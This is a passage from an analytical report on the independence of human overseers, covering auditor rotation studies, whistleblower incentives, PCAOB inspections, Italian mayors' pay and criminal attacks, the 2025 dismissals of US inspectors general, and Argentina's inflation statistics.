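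If a company had working capital of 20 on sales of 100 last year, and sales have grown to 110, the formula predicts working capital of 22 this year. If the accounts show 25, the abnormal part is 3, or 2.7% of sales. Customers may simply have paid late, but the company may also have recorded sales too early or overvalued its stock.

On average, this measure was lower in the third term than in the first by 1.2% of sales. For a company with sales of €100 million, that is about €1.2 million less of this questionable kind of asset. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta take more cautious accounts as a sign of better auditing and conclude that auditors became stricter once they could not be reappointed.

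Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the same rule in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* and concluded against it. Accounts were lower in quality in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. New firms charged 16% less than normal in the first year although they worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They recovered the discount through higher fees in later years, and departing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Departing firms did not reduce their effort, so the common worry that they would appears unfounded, at least in Italy.

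Both studies found that audits were better late in the nine years than at the start, but they explain the improvement differently. The rule improves audits if auditors do better because they can no longer be reappointed, but it does harm if they do better because they have got to know the client, since it makes them start again.

The second term could help settle this, because by then auditors know the client but still want to be reappointed. In a simple comparison of averages, the first and second terms did not differ significantly, which counts against gradual learning. But the difference between the second and third terms was also small, and it was marginally significant only for accounts that looked inflated. Disciplinary records give some support to the learning explanation. Of the partners whom the Italian stock market regulator suspended for poor work on listed companies between 1992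 and 2004, 58% were in their first three years with the client, while first terms made up only 39% of the accounts in the study.

Rotation may also make new auditors more dependent on the client when they know least about it. A firm that loses money in its first year because of the discount needs to be reappointed to recover the loss.

Italy also required audit partners to rotate within the firm. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021) found in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that new partners appeared to improve audits, but that changing firms brought no additional benefit after accounting for partner changes. They caution that partner rotation may have worked only because firm rotation was also in force.

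Spain and South Korea provide weaker evidence than their frequent mention in this debate suggests. Spain repealed its rotation rule before any company had to change audit firms, and a study comparing the years before and after the repeal found no significant difference in audit quality. In South Korea, a regulator can impose a new auditor on companies that it thinks likely to manipulate their accounts. Those companies manipulated their accounts less afterwards, but being singled out by the regulator may alone have made them more careful, so the result is weak evidence about rotation on a fixed schedule.

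### The European rule of 2014

The European Union adopted a rule in 2014 requiring all listed companies to change audit firms periodically. The usual limit is ten years, but countries may allow 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender and 24 if two firms share the work. Audit partners must hand over to a colleague after at most seven years. Companies with long-serving auditors had until 2020 or 2023 to comply.

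Dutch companies changed audit firms sooner because their parliament had planned an eight-year limit starting in January 2014. The Netherlands later postponed this rule and then dropped it in favour of the European one, but many companies had already switched. Comparing audits before and after the official European date would therefore have missed most of the effect.

De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, examined Dutch annual reports for 2012 to 2016 and found that errors were more likely in first-year audits. They suspect that discounts for large, prestigious clients made this worse. Their survey still found broad support for rotation, even among auditors, who had opposed it when it was introduced.

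A wider study supports the idea that a new audit firm takes a fresh look. European auditors must describe the *key audit matters*, the issues that needed the most attention, such as the value of a recent acquisition. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, tracked these lists in 6,103 annual reports from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner from the same firm did. The effect was limited to the year of the change and was about the same whether the law forced the change or the company chose it, so the end date doesn't seem to matter for this outcome.

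A different list is not necessarily better. The Dutch and European findings can both be true if new firms notice things their predecessors had stopped looking at but also miss errors because they don't yet understand the business. *Auditor rotation*, a research review by Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), concludes that firm rotation has had limited or negative effects on quality and that partner rotation may strike a better balance. The American results suggest that even the case for partner rotation is modest where auditors already face other checks.

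### Unemployment benefits

Unlike auditors who rotate, an employee who reports her employer may lose her job. Her financial loss then depends partly on how much the state pays in unemployment benefits.

If a worker earns $800 a week and expects to spend 20 weeks finding another job on benefits of $350 a week, dismissal would cost her $9,000. Raising the benefit to $400 would reduce that cost to $8,000 without changing her employer's freedom to dismiss her. American states set their own benefit levels and raise them at different times, so researchers can compare complaints across states.

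Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), who also worked on the False Claims Act study, used these increases to test whether the financial loss from dismissal keeps employees quiet. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator after their state raised benefits. This supports the explanation that fear of this loss had deterred them from complaining earlier, since higher benefits made being fired less costly but had no direct connection to safety.

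Economic changes might lead a state to raise unemployment benefits and can also affect workplace safety, so the comparison depends on how well researchers account for local conditions. In the Hamburg experiment, weak employees used legal protection to save their jobs by accusing innocent employers. Unlike that protection, unemployment benefits give people no reason to invent a complaint, because people receive them whether or not they have reported anyone. But states can generally refuse benefits to people dismissed for misconduct, and retaliating employers often accuse workers of misconduct.

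### Larger rewards for whistleblowers

Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Critics of such rewards expect that employees will file baseless lawsuits in the hope of a payout, and will go to court without first giving their company a chance to fix the problem.

Dey and colleagues tested both predictions with three appeals court rulings, issued at different times, that raised the damages or penalties companies might have to pay or strengthened whistleblowers' bargaining position in settlement talks. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by one circuit's appeals court binds only the district courts below it. The researchers could therefore compare lawsuits in the affected districts with lawsuits elsewhere. Appeals courts assign cases to randomly selected panels of three judges, so a local surge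 in fraud is unlikely to have produced the rulings.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected districts, and the share who had first complained internally did not fall. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The share of lawsuits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%.

If the ruling had brought in many weak claims, the last two figures should have fallen. Suppose whistleblowers in a district filed 1,000 lawsuits before the ruling, and 280 ended in a settlement. Adding 69 worthless lawsuits and changing nothing else would have lowered the settlement rate from 28% to about 26%, but the actual rate rose.

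That doesn't prove the new claims were stronger than the old ones. When a company stands to pay more, the government has more to gain from joining a case and more reason to investigate it thoroughly. One kind of ruling directly increased whistleblowers' bargaining power, so it could have raised the settlement rate even if the claims were no better. Some of the extra lawsuits may also have been weak, but outweighed by these gains. The evidence against the critics' second prediction is more straightforward, although it covers only people who eventually sued.

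The reward most resembles the Hamburg experiment's protection for confirmed reports, because a whistleblower is paid only if the government recovers money. It has the same weakness, since the payment comes years after the employee may have lost her income. The European Union's whistleblower directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards.

### Inspecting the auditors

A regulator can also discourage silence. Adverse opinions on companies' internal controls had become steadily rarer, so in 2009 the PCAOB and the Securities and Exchange Commission worried that auditors were overlooking weaknesses. The PCAOB told its inspectors to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls and to publish the faults they found.

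*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, a 2015 draft by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, tests whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after worse inspection reports. Every auditor of American listed companies is subject to inspection, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. It instead uses differences in firms' deficiency rates, meaning the share of a firm's inspected audits in which inspectors found faulty work on controls. It compares each firm's adverse opinions after a report with the firm's own record in other years and with the general trend.

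The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 2.0% at a firm with a low deficiency rate (10th percentile) and 5.2% at a firm with a high one (90th percentile). For a firm with 100 such clients, that is about two adverse opinions a year versus five. Auditors issued these opinions even though clients often punish the office or partner responsible.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors issued more adverse opinions just to protect themselves, whether or not the clients deserved them. After a critical inspection, audit firms became more likely to issue adverse opinions to clients whose accounts for the same period turned out to be materially wrong, and these clients very probably had weak controls. Audit fees also rose, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work, though the rise was statistically significant only for the large firms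 that the PCAOB inspects every year.

Issuing more adverse opinions would also have done little to protect firms from criticism by inspectors. The inspectors judged the testing behind an opinion and found it inadequate in 17% of the audits they inspected. They found a poor assessment of known weaknesses in 2%, but they never faulted a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection reports later.

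The main remaining doubt is about timing. A firm whose standards have slipped will get a bad report, but it may also be about to correct itself for other reasons, such as a new head of audit quality. The PCAOB also doesn't choose audits for inspection at random, so a firm's deficiency rate may not reflect its work as a whole. Within these limits, the study suggests that auditors report more when they have reason to fear someone other than the client. The inspections resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that inspectors mostly reviewed the auditors' work and did not measure the company's controls themselves.

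### Higher pay and more attacks in Italian towns

All these measures aim to make overseers less dependent on the party they check. A study of Italian mayors shows how that party may respond. Although mayors are not overseers in the usual sense, they award public contracts that criminal groups want, and they can face retaliation for refusing those groups, much as overseers can for an adverse finding.

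Italian law ties mayors' pay to their town's population. At 5,000 residents in the latest census, a mayor's monthly salary rises by 28.6%, from €1,953 to €2,511. Towns with 4,900 and 5,100 people are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the pay. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design. It requires that towns can't control which side of the threshold they fall on, and there was no suspicious cluster of towns just above 5,000.

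Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared these towns using records of 2,464 criminal threats and attacks on public officials from 2014 to 2020. Criminals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to target mayors and their cabinets in towns just above the line than in towns just below it, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). The spread of the data implies that about 5% of cabinets just below the line were targeted, so the risk was roughly twice as high just above it.

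The likely reason is that better-paid officials were harder to bribe. In cases proved by Italian authorities, bribes were typically €2,000 to €3,000, while the higher salary added almost €6,700 a year. In an earlier draft, *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) examined more than half a million public contracts. Towns above the line were less likely to price contracts just low enough to avoid stricter competition rules. They also invited more firms to bid, and the winners did less subcontracting, a common way to pay off a corrupt deal. The differences were largest for public works, where criminal firms are most active.

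The higher pay didn't seem to attract a different kind of mayor, since mayors on the two sides of the line looked alike on sixteen characteristics. In towns that kept the same mayor, Pulejo and Querubín found that contracting improved only after the 2011 census had raised the pay. The change in incentives made existing officials stricter, which is the counterpart of deterrence.

Several checks link the attacks to mayors' pay. Town councillors, who get no rise at 5,000 residents, were not attacked more often in towns above that threshold. Nor did ordinary citizens with a grievance assault mayors more often in those towns. Excluding attacks that the victims had reported themselves made almost no difference, so better-paid mayors were probably not just more likely to report attacks.

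Some other rules change at 5,000 residents. The most relevant one assigns more experienced accountants to review larger towns' budgets, which could make corruption harder regardless of pay. Pulejo and Querubín therefore looked only at attacks from before the new accountants started work. The estimates were about as large, but less precise.

Most of the violence was meant to frighten. Nearly half of the incidents were threats, only about a tenth were shootings or physical assaults, and one person was killed in seven years. Attacks were more common against cabinets in their first term (9.2%) than in their second (4.9%). Criminals may have given up on mayors they couldn't intimidate, or some mayors may have given in or left office. The attack rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and each has very different implications for oversight.

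Higher salaries made bribery more expensive in these towns, and criminal groups turned to threats, the other tool in the model by Dal Bó and colleagues. The reform achieved its purpose of cleaner contracting, but officials became less safe. A count of attacks would have made the better-run towns look worse. A body that raises its overseers' pay, or otherwise makes them harder to influence, should therefore expect more retaliation and protect them before it starts.

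### How the measures compare

Most of these measures affect deterrence, and none was designed to change who applies to be an overseer or who chooses among the applicants.

| Measure | Channel it acts on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation | Deterrence, because the partner has less to gain from pleasing the client | Mixed: stricter audits in China, little change in the United States |
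| Firm rotation | Deterrence, for the firm as well as the partner | Weak for better audits; fairly good for more errors and higher costs early on |
| Unemployment benefits | Deterrence, because dismissal costs less | Moderate: one study of changes in state benefits |
| Larger whistleblower rewards | Deterrence, because a possible reward offsets the risk | Good for more lawsuits, moderate for the absence of a flood of weak claims |
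| Inspection of auditors | Deterrence in reverse, because silence becomes risky | Moderate: consistent checks but no uninspected group |
| Higher pay for mayors | Bribery, with more retaliation as a side effect | Good for small Italian towns, indirect for overseers |

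## The removal of United States inspectors general

Unlike the criminals who threatened Italian mayors, a US president has legal power over his overseers. He can dismiss the inspectors general who check his departments, and in the first weeks of 2025 President Trump dismissed most of those then in office. Public records show who was dismissed, who replaced them and how many reports their offices published afterwards. The figures are hard to interpret, though, because staff cuts and a long government shutdown followed within a year.

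### The 1978 Act

In 1978, a few years after the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Inspector General Act, which placed offices of auditors and investigators inside the major departments. Each office is led by an inspector general who reports to both the department head and Congress. With narrow exceptions, nobody in the department may stop her from opening an investigation or issuing a subpoena. Every six months she must report to Congress on her office's work, and the department head may not edit the report. The law also requires presidents to choose inspectors general "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability", as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*.

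The original Inspector General Act required a president who removed an inspector general to give Congress his reasons, and a 2008 amendment made him do so 30 days in advance. In 2022 Congress began requiring detailed reasons for each removal. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, traces that change to removals in Trump's first term. The notice gives members of Congress time to object, but they cannot block the removal.

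When a post is vacant, an acting inspector general usually fills it, often the former deputy. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days from the start of the vacancy. Since 2022 the president has had to pick acting inspectors general from the senior staff of inspector general offices, which would have ruled out Howard Elliott's appointment at the Department of Transportation in 2020. Neither rule requires the president to nominate a permanent successor. At the Justice Department, the time limit ended Don Berthiaume's acting service in January 2026. The deputy, William Blier, then did the job without the title, according to Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026).

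It is uncertain whether acting heads are weaker overseers. For a 2018 report on vacancies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed inspectors general and their staff, who mostly said an acting head made little difference to their work. But staff may not notice that their office has become more cautious, or may not want to admit it. They also answered when no president had carried out a mass dismissal for more than 35 years.

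### The removals of 1981 and 2020

President Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in January 1981, then reappointed some of them after members of Congress objected. The Act was less than three years old, and presidents did not yet have to give advance notice of removals. Later presidents mostly kept the inspectors general they inherited. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one for an alleged cause, according to Pasternak.

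The removals of 2020 were more selective. Between early April and mid-May, Trump moved to remove the inspectors general of the intelligence community and four departments. PolitiFact noted at the time that he had fully dismissed only one, Michael Atkinson of the intelligence community. Steve Linick at the State Department was still in his notice period, and the other three were acting officials who returned to their previous jobs. Atkinson had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, so his removal fits the pattern of retaliation for an adverse finding.

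### Whom Trump dismissed in 2025

On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. When reporters asked Trump about them, he replied "I don't know them", according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

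If that is true, he can't have selected them for dismissal because they were strict. Politics may have played a part, since the Washington Examiner's *Democratic donors among inspectors general dismissed by Trump* found that at least six had given money to Democratic committees. But Trump had nominated some of the others, including Mark Greenblatt at the Department of the Interior. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that Trump acted in retaliation or to prevent unwanted investigations. Prevention would not require him to know anything about the individuals, because a president who wants fewer investigations and can't tell strict inspectors general from compliant ones may dismiss both.

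Such a dismissal leaves the average mix of strict and compliant inspectors general unchanged until the replacements arrive. Suppose a president inherits 24 inspectors general, half of them strict, and dismisses 18 without looking at their records. On average, nine strict and nine compliant ones leave, and three of each remain. If half of the 18 replacements are strict, the strict share stays at 50%. If only one in five replacements is strict, the share falls to about 28%. Selective entry causes the whole decline in this example, whereas in the turnover formula selective exit also contributes.

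The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 inspectors general at Cabinet departments lost their posts. The exceptions were Michael Horowitz at Justice, who left for the Federal Reserve in June 2025, and Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security. In early 2026 Cuffari wrote to congressional committees that his department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work, including by denying or revoking access to at least eight databases. The letter counts against seeing him as a compliant overseer whom a president had reason to keep, even though the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes his time in office as full of accusations of impropriety and interference.

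Later removals look more selective. On February 10, 2025, Paul Martin, inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, published a five-page warning. The administration had frozen aid and put most of the agency's humanitarian staff on leave or furlough, and Martin wrote that this had weakened checks on $8.2 billion of unspent aid. Trump dismissed him the next day. Even if Martin's office had issued such a warning every month, an unrelated dismissal would have fallen on the day after a warning about one time in 30. The administration was dismantling USAID and might soon have dismissed him anyway. But it had left him in place in January, so the warning is probably why Trump dismissed him when he did.

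Two other removals followed conflicts over access to information. In May 2025 René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education, told House committees that the department was obstructing her review of its staff cuts. Trump removed her from the acting post less than two weeks later. In November he dismissed Joe Allen of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who according to press reports was about to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating. Pasternak calls Rocque's removal retaliatory. The timing supports that interpretation for both removals, but three removals are too few to estimate how much more often strict inspectors general lose their posts than others do. A fourth removal, at the Export-Import Bank in October, had no stated reason.

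The smaller removals may have frightened colleagues more than the large one. Martin's dismissal suggested that inspectors general could protect their jobs by staying silent. The January dismissals did not suggest this, because a president who dismisses nearly everyone also removes those who have held back. They may instead have frightened people by showing that the president could ignore the notice rule.

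### Who replaced them

The new appointees' careers are the best evidence of selective entry. Government Executive's *Most newly confirmed Trump inspectors general previously worked in his administration* (2026) reports that six of the first eight inspectors general confirmed by the Senate in Trump's second term had worked in his first or second administration. Three of those six, at Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the intelligence community, had been senior advisers to the heads of the agencies they now examine. A seventh, Anthony D'Esposito at the Department of Labor, had been a Republican congressman. Thomas Bell, at the health department, told senators at his hearing that he would audit and investigate its agencies "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the health secretary.

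Earlier presidents had also appointed inspectors general with political backgrounds. In 2005, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform counted more than 60% of George W. Bush's inspectors general as having political experience, such as work in a Republican White House, and fewer than 20% as having audit experience. Among Bill Clinton's, fewer than 25% had political experience and more than 60% had audit experience. The staff produced these figures to criticise Bush and decided what counted as political, and Bush had appointed only about a dozen inspectors general by then. If D'Esposito is included, seven of Trump's eight appointees had a political background, a higher share than even this count found for Bush. The posts held by former advisers are more unusual, as Pasternak found only one earlier appointment with that kind of conflict, in 1981.

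In the spring of 2026, by contrast, Trump nominated two people from inspector general offices, Berthiaume for Justice and Heidi Semann for Education. Greenblatt, a persistent critic of Trump's earlier choices, called Berthiaume's nomination "a home run". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Veteran Takes Watchdog Role as Trump Shakes Up Oversight* reported that former Justice officials were relieved when he became acting head in 2025. Both nominees had served as acting inspectors general before Trump chose them for the permanent job. Critics expect acting heads in that position to be cautious, although nothing suggests that either of them was.

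A political career is only a rough sign that an inspector general will be lenient. William Kirk, one of the six who had worked for Trump, had also worked in the inspector general's office of the Environmental Protection Agency. Appointees' conduct in office is better evidence, and more is known about Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs than about the others, from NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, published in August 2026.

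Mason ended her office's public alerts about urgent problems after the department complained that they distracted senior staff. She also delayed reports on the department's troubled electronic health records. NOTUS obtained drafts with sections on the loss of primary care doctors that she cut from the final report. Her staff were told that these sections were outside the report's scope. Mason told NOTUS that the alerts had been burdensome and had little effect, that staff complaints about shortages were "hearsay", and that her office remained independent because she alone made the final decisions. She and her critics agree on some of the facts, including the end of the alerts, but disagree on whether she made these changes to improve the office's work or to spare the department.

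About 990 people work in Mason's office. The turnover formula counts every overseer equally, but an inspector general decides what hundreds of auditors and investigators may publish. Replacing one strict head with a compliant one can therefore suppress the findings of many strict people who keep their jobs. The effect can also be quicker to reverse, since a later strict head would inherit those people if they had not left.

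### What staff say about fear

Eleven current and former employees told NOTUS that new inspectors general were helping the president and his appointees in ways that broke the law on independence. One senior official said acting career officials were "scared to death to do anything". An Education employee said nobody wanted to speak up, and a Veterans Affairs employee said Mason's office blackballed people who gave her feedback. Another senior official described a fear of writing anything the inspector general would not want to publish.

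Some of this fear follows personnel decisions. Soon after D'Esposito took office at the Department of Labor, he dismissed the career official who ran investigations, according to two people familiar with the decision. The official had been leading an inquiry into the labor secretary, who had served in Congress with D'Esposito. At Education, the inspector general's office moved a senior investigator, Terry Harris, to a technology job without law enforcement powers. A colleague said this had made agents worry about "anything that puts us on anyone's radar". D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS, and the Education office declined to comment on its employee's concerns. A White House spokesperson said Trump was restoring integrity and transparency and called his nominees highly qualified.

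These accounts are the most direct evidence of deterrence, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and most of those who did spoke anonymously. Fear is also hard to distinguish from obedience. An auditor who leaves out a finding because her new boss would delete it may not be afraid, and she might put it back under a different boss even without new legal protection.

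Some offices did speak up. The Education Department inspector general's report on the department's staff cuts included a section on information the department had withheld. Homeland Security's inspector general recorded more than 20 delays or denials of information in six months. In April 2026 the Justice Department inspector general's office announced an audit of how the department had released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a politically awkward subject for the president.

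GAO has also become more cautious, even though it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had not started "a couple jobs" because departments would not have cooperated, and that staff were spending extra time on the tone of reports. Departments can thus discourage overseers by withholding information, even when they have no control over the overseers' jobs.

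### Fewer reports, for several possible reasons

The Partnership for Public Service counted the reports that inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, from October 2025 to March 2026. The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than the average for 2020 to 2024. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

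Staff cuts alone might explain the drop in audits. If 81% of the staff produce 85% of the audit reports, each remaining employee is producing about 5% more than before. The same calculation shows a larger fall in investigative reports than in staff, especially in the three offices that lost the most people:

| | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports | Change in investigative reports per employee |
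|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% | −7% |
| Treasury | −31% | −55% | −35% |
| Education | −28% | −54% | −36% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% | −45% |

The last column is approximate because the staff figures come from two months after the half-year ended. Piper writes in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the average office lost only 10% of its staff in the administration's first year. Based on that figure, audit reports per employee fell by about 6% and investigative reports per employee by about 17%.

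The Partnership says investigations fell more steeply because offices can choose which cases to open. An office that loses a quarter of its staff must still do the work the law requires, so it cuts back on the rest. Frightened overseers would also cut investigations first, since an investigation they never open attracts no attention.

A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 also reduced output. There was no comparable shutdown from 2020 to 2024. The Partnership cites the shutdown as a reason offices published their six-monthly summaries late, but does not adjust the number of reports for it. If every office had stopped work completely for those 43 days, output for the half-year would have fallen by about 24%, even if staffing and inspectors' courage had stayed the same. Some offices probably kept part of their staff working, so the real effect was smaller.

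Even if work had stopped completely for 43 days, that and a quarter fewer staff would together have reduced investigative reports at Housing and Urban Development by about 43%, but they fell by 59%. The gap could be due to fear, new priorities or the loss of experienced investigators. It could also be partly chance, because the offices with the largest falls out of a dozen or so will usually include some that had an unlucky half-year.

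The Partnership counted reports without judging their content, so a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a whole department. Its researchers see little reason to think that offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. But a decline could also go undetected, because an office that removed criticism of senior officials but issued as many reports as before would appear unaffected.

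There was also no comparison group, because staff cuts and the shutdown affected departments across the government and few departments kept their previous inspector general. A better test would compare reports on different subjects from the same office. A staff shortage should reduce reports on dishonest contractors and reports on the department's own leaders to a similar extent, but fear of the leadership should mainly reduce the second kind. GAO's audits could provide a further check where GAO and the inspector general examine the same programme. For now, the figures show that oversight has declined, and staff cuts and the shutdown can account for most of the average decline. They provide little evidence about how much of the rest is due to fear.

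### The case for letting presidents remove them

Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the president's side when eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that presidents normally need no cause to dismiss officials they appoint, and that inspectors general fit none of the narrow exceptions. America First Legal, a conservative group that helped file the brief, warned that a ruling for the inspectors general would make the executive branch less accountable.

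There are also practical arguments for letting the president remove inspectors general. They can issue subpoenas, start criminal inquiries and ruin careers, but voters don't elect them. The president also benefits from their work, because he can't personally detect fraud in departments that employ millions of people. If he doesn't trust an inspector general, he may reasonably want a replacement whose reports he will act on. The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model is in a similar position.

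Poor inspectors general would be hard to deal with if they couldn't be removed. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found serious problems with the work of the committee of their own council that investigates complaints against them. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, reviewed 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Many of the other complaints may have been baseless or about people outside its remit. But the committee's rules required a second legal review before it rejected a complaint as frivolous, and it had no process for doing one, so it may have missed some valid complaints. The five completed investigations that GAO examined should each have taken no more than 150 days, but they took between 427 and 1,246.

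The committee can only recommend action to whoever appointed the inspector general. If that person could not dismiss the inspector general, even proven misconduct might have no consequence. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the council about these failures. The council's chair by then was Mason, whom the other inspectors general had elected in March (Government Executive, 2026). House Republicans have advanced a bill to abolish the council and give some of its work to the White House budget office, which would bring that work closer to the president.

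These are good reasons to let a president remove an inspector general, but they don't justify the January 2025 removals. The White House accused none of the 17 of misconduct or poor work, and the Act already allowed Trump to remove any of them after a month's notice and an explanation. He also kept Cuffari, one of the inspectors general with the most accusations against him.

### The courts after *Trump v. Slaughter*

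The eight officials who sued did not get their jobs back. In September 2025 the district judge, Ana Reyes, found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, Government Executive (2025) reported. But courts order this kind of reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify. Trump could lawfully remove the officials again once he gave notice and reasons, according to Law&Crime's account of her opinion. A month later he dismissed the Export-Import Bank's inspector general, again without proper notice.

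Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to schedule a conference for late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, as ongoing. Back pay is the main remedy still at issue. If a court limited it to the notice period, ignoring the rule would cost the government about a month's salary for each official. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, retaliation this cheap makes it easy to silence an overseer.

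In *Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not restrict the president to dismissing FTC commissioners for specified causes. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to apply to dozens of similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

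The ruling makes stronger protection for inspectors general much harder to enact, although it does not directly change the law on them, because the president never needed a cause to remove them. The for-cause limit that the House once passed closely resembles the rule that the Court struck down. Supporters of the limit could argue that inspectors general do not make regulations or decide cases, two of the powers the Court stressed. The government could reply that they investigate crimes, which is a typical executive task.

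The requirement to give notice and reasons is easier to defend because it only delays a removal. The administration has nevertheless called the Act an unconstitutional intrusion on the president's powers. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether Congress may impose that kind of procedure, or whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint and supervise. The second question matters a great deal for the roughly half of inspectors general who are appointed by the head or board of their agency.

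Lower courts are now deciding how far *Slaughter* applies. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) concerned Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had removed without stating a cause. The district judge, Jesse Furman, considered whether the Constitution permits civil service law to limit dismissals to causes that promote "the efficiency of the service". In October 2026 he upheld the limits and found dismissals like Comey's unlawful, Wagner (2026) reported. Auditors and investigators do most of the work in inspector general offices, and many have the same protection, so the reasoning would help them if it survives on appeal. In November a federal appeals court was still considering how *Slaughter* applies to two minor government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

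The Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee who used to advise the head of the department she would examine. This power addresses selective entry more directly than any limit on dismissal does. In December 2025, senators approved five of Trump's nominees in a single party-line vote, 53 to 43.

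## Statisticians and judges over longer periods

The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 have been gone for less than two years, and there is no independent record of what their offices should have found since. Older cases from Argentina and Japan cover much longer periods. In 2007, Argentina's government replaced the people who measured inflation, and outside economists then measured prices themselves. In Japan, researchers followed judges' careers for a decade after the judges ruled for or against the government.

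### Argentina replaces its price statisticians

Inflation in Argentina rose above 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) reports that in January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. These statisticians were overseers in the sense that a high inflation figure reflected badly on the government's economic policy.

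Graciela Bevacqua, who led Argentina's price index team, says the government dismissed her for refusing orders to manipulate data, according to GlobalCapital's *Wrong number*. Her replacement, Beatriz Paglieri, had advised the minister who appointed her. LatinFinance (2007) reported that Clyde Trabuchi, who was responsible for statistics, resigned and that the government gave the job to Ana María Edwin, the institute's head of human resources. Days after the 2007 presidential election, the government sacked four more employees for alleged "disloyalty", according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*.

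The departures look like selective exit, since INDEC workers said the government was replacing people who opposed its changes. It was harder to predict how the new managers would behave. Edwin already worked at the institute. Goldman Sachs welcomed the new appointments as a step towards restoring the institute's credibility, but thought it was too early to say whether the interference had ended.

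INDEC reported 8.5% inflation for 2007, while a group of its former experts estimated 22%, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). But the former experts were in a dispute with the government that had removed them, so their estimate needed independent confirmation.

### Measuring inflation from supermarket websites

From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo used software to record the prices on supermarket websites every day. He weighted each category of goods as INDEC did and compared the result with the official figures for food, drinks and household products. Online prices rose by an average of 20.1% a year, compared with 8.4% in the official figures. Over the whole period, online prices more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35%.

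The same method closely matched official inflation in four other countries. In Chile it gave 3.0% a year against an official 3.2%, and in Venezuela, where inflation was high, it gave 27.4% against 29.4%. Cavallo then tested whether his choice of shop or products explained the gap in Argentina. A second supermarket and a sample limited to price-controlled goods both showed inflation far above the official rate. He also rebuilt INDEC's basic food basket, whose exact contents were public. Its cost rose by 91% in online prices and 31% in the official figures.

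Cavallo's data begin nine months after the first dismissals, so they cannot show that the index was accurate before then. The GDP deflator, an official measure of prices across the whole economy, provides some evidence for the earlier period. It moved closely with the consumer index from 1994 to 2006 and then rose considerably faster. The government had less reason to hold the deflator down, because few voters follow it.

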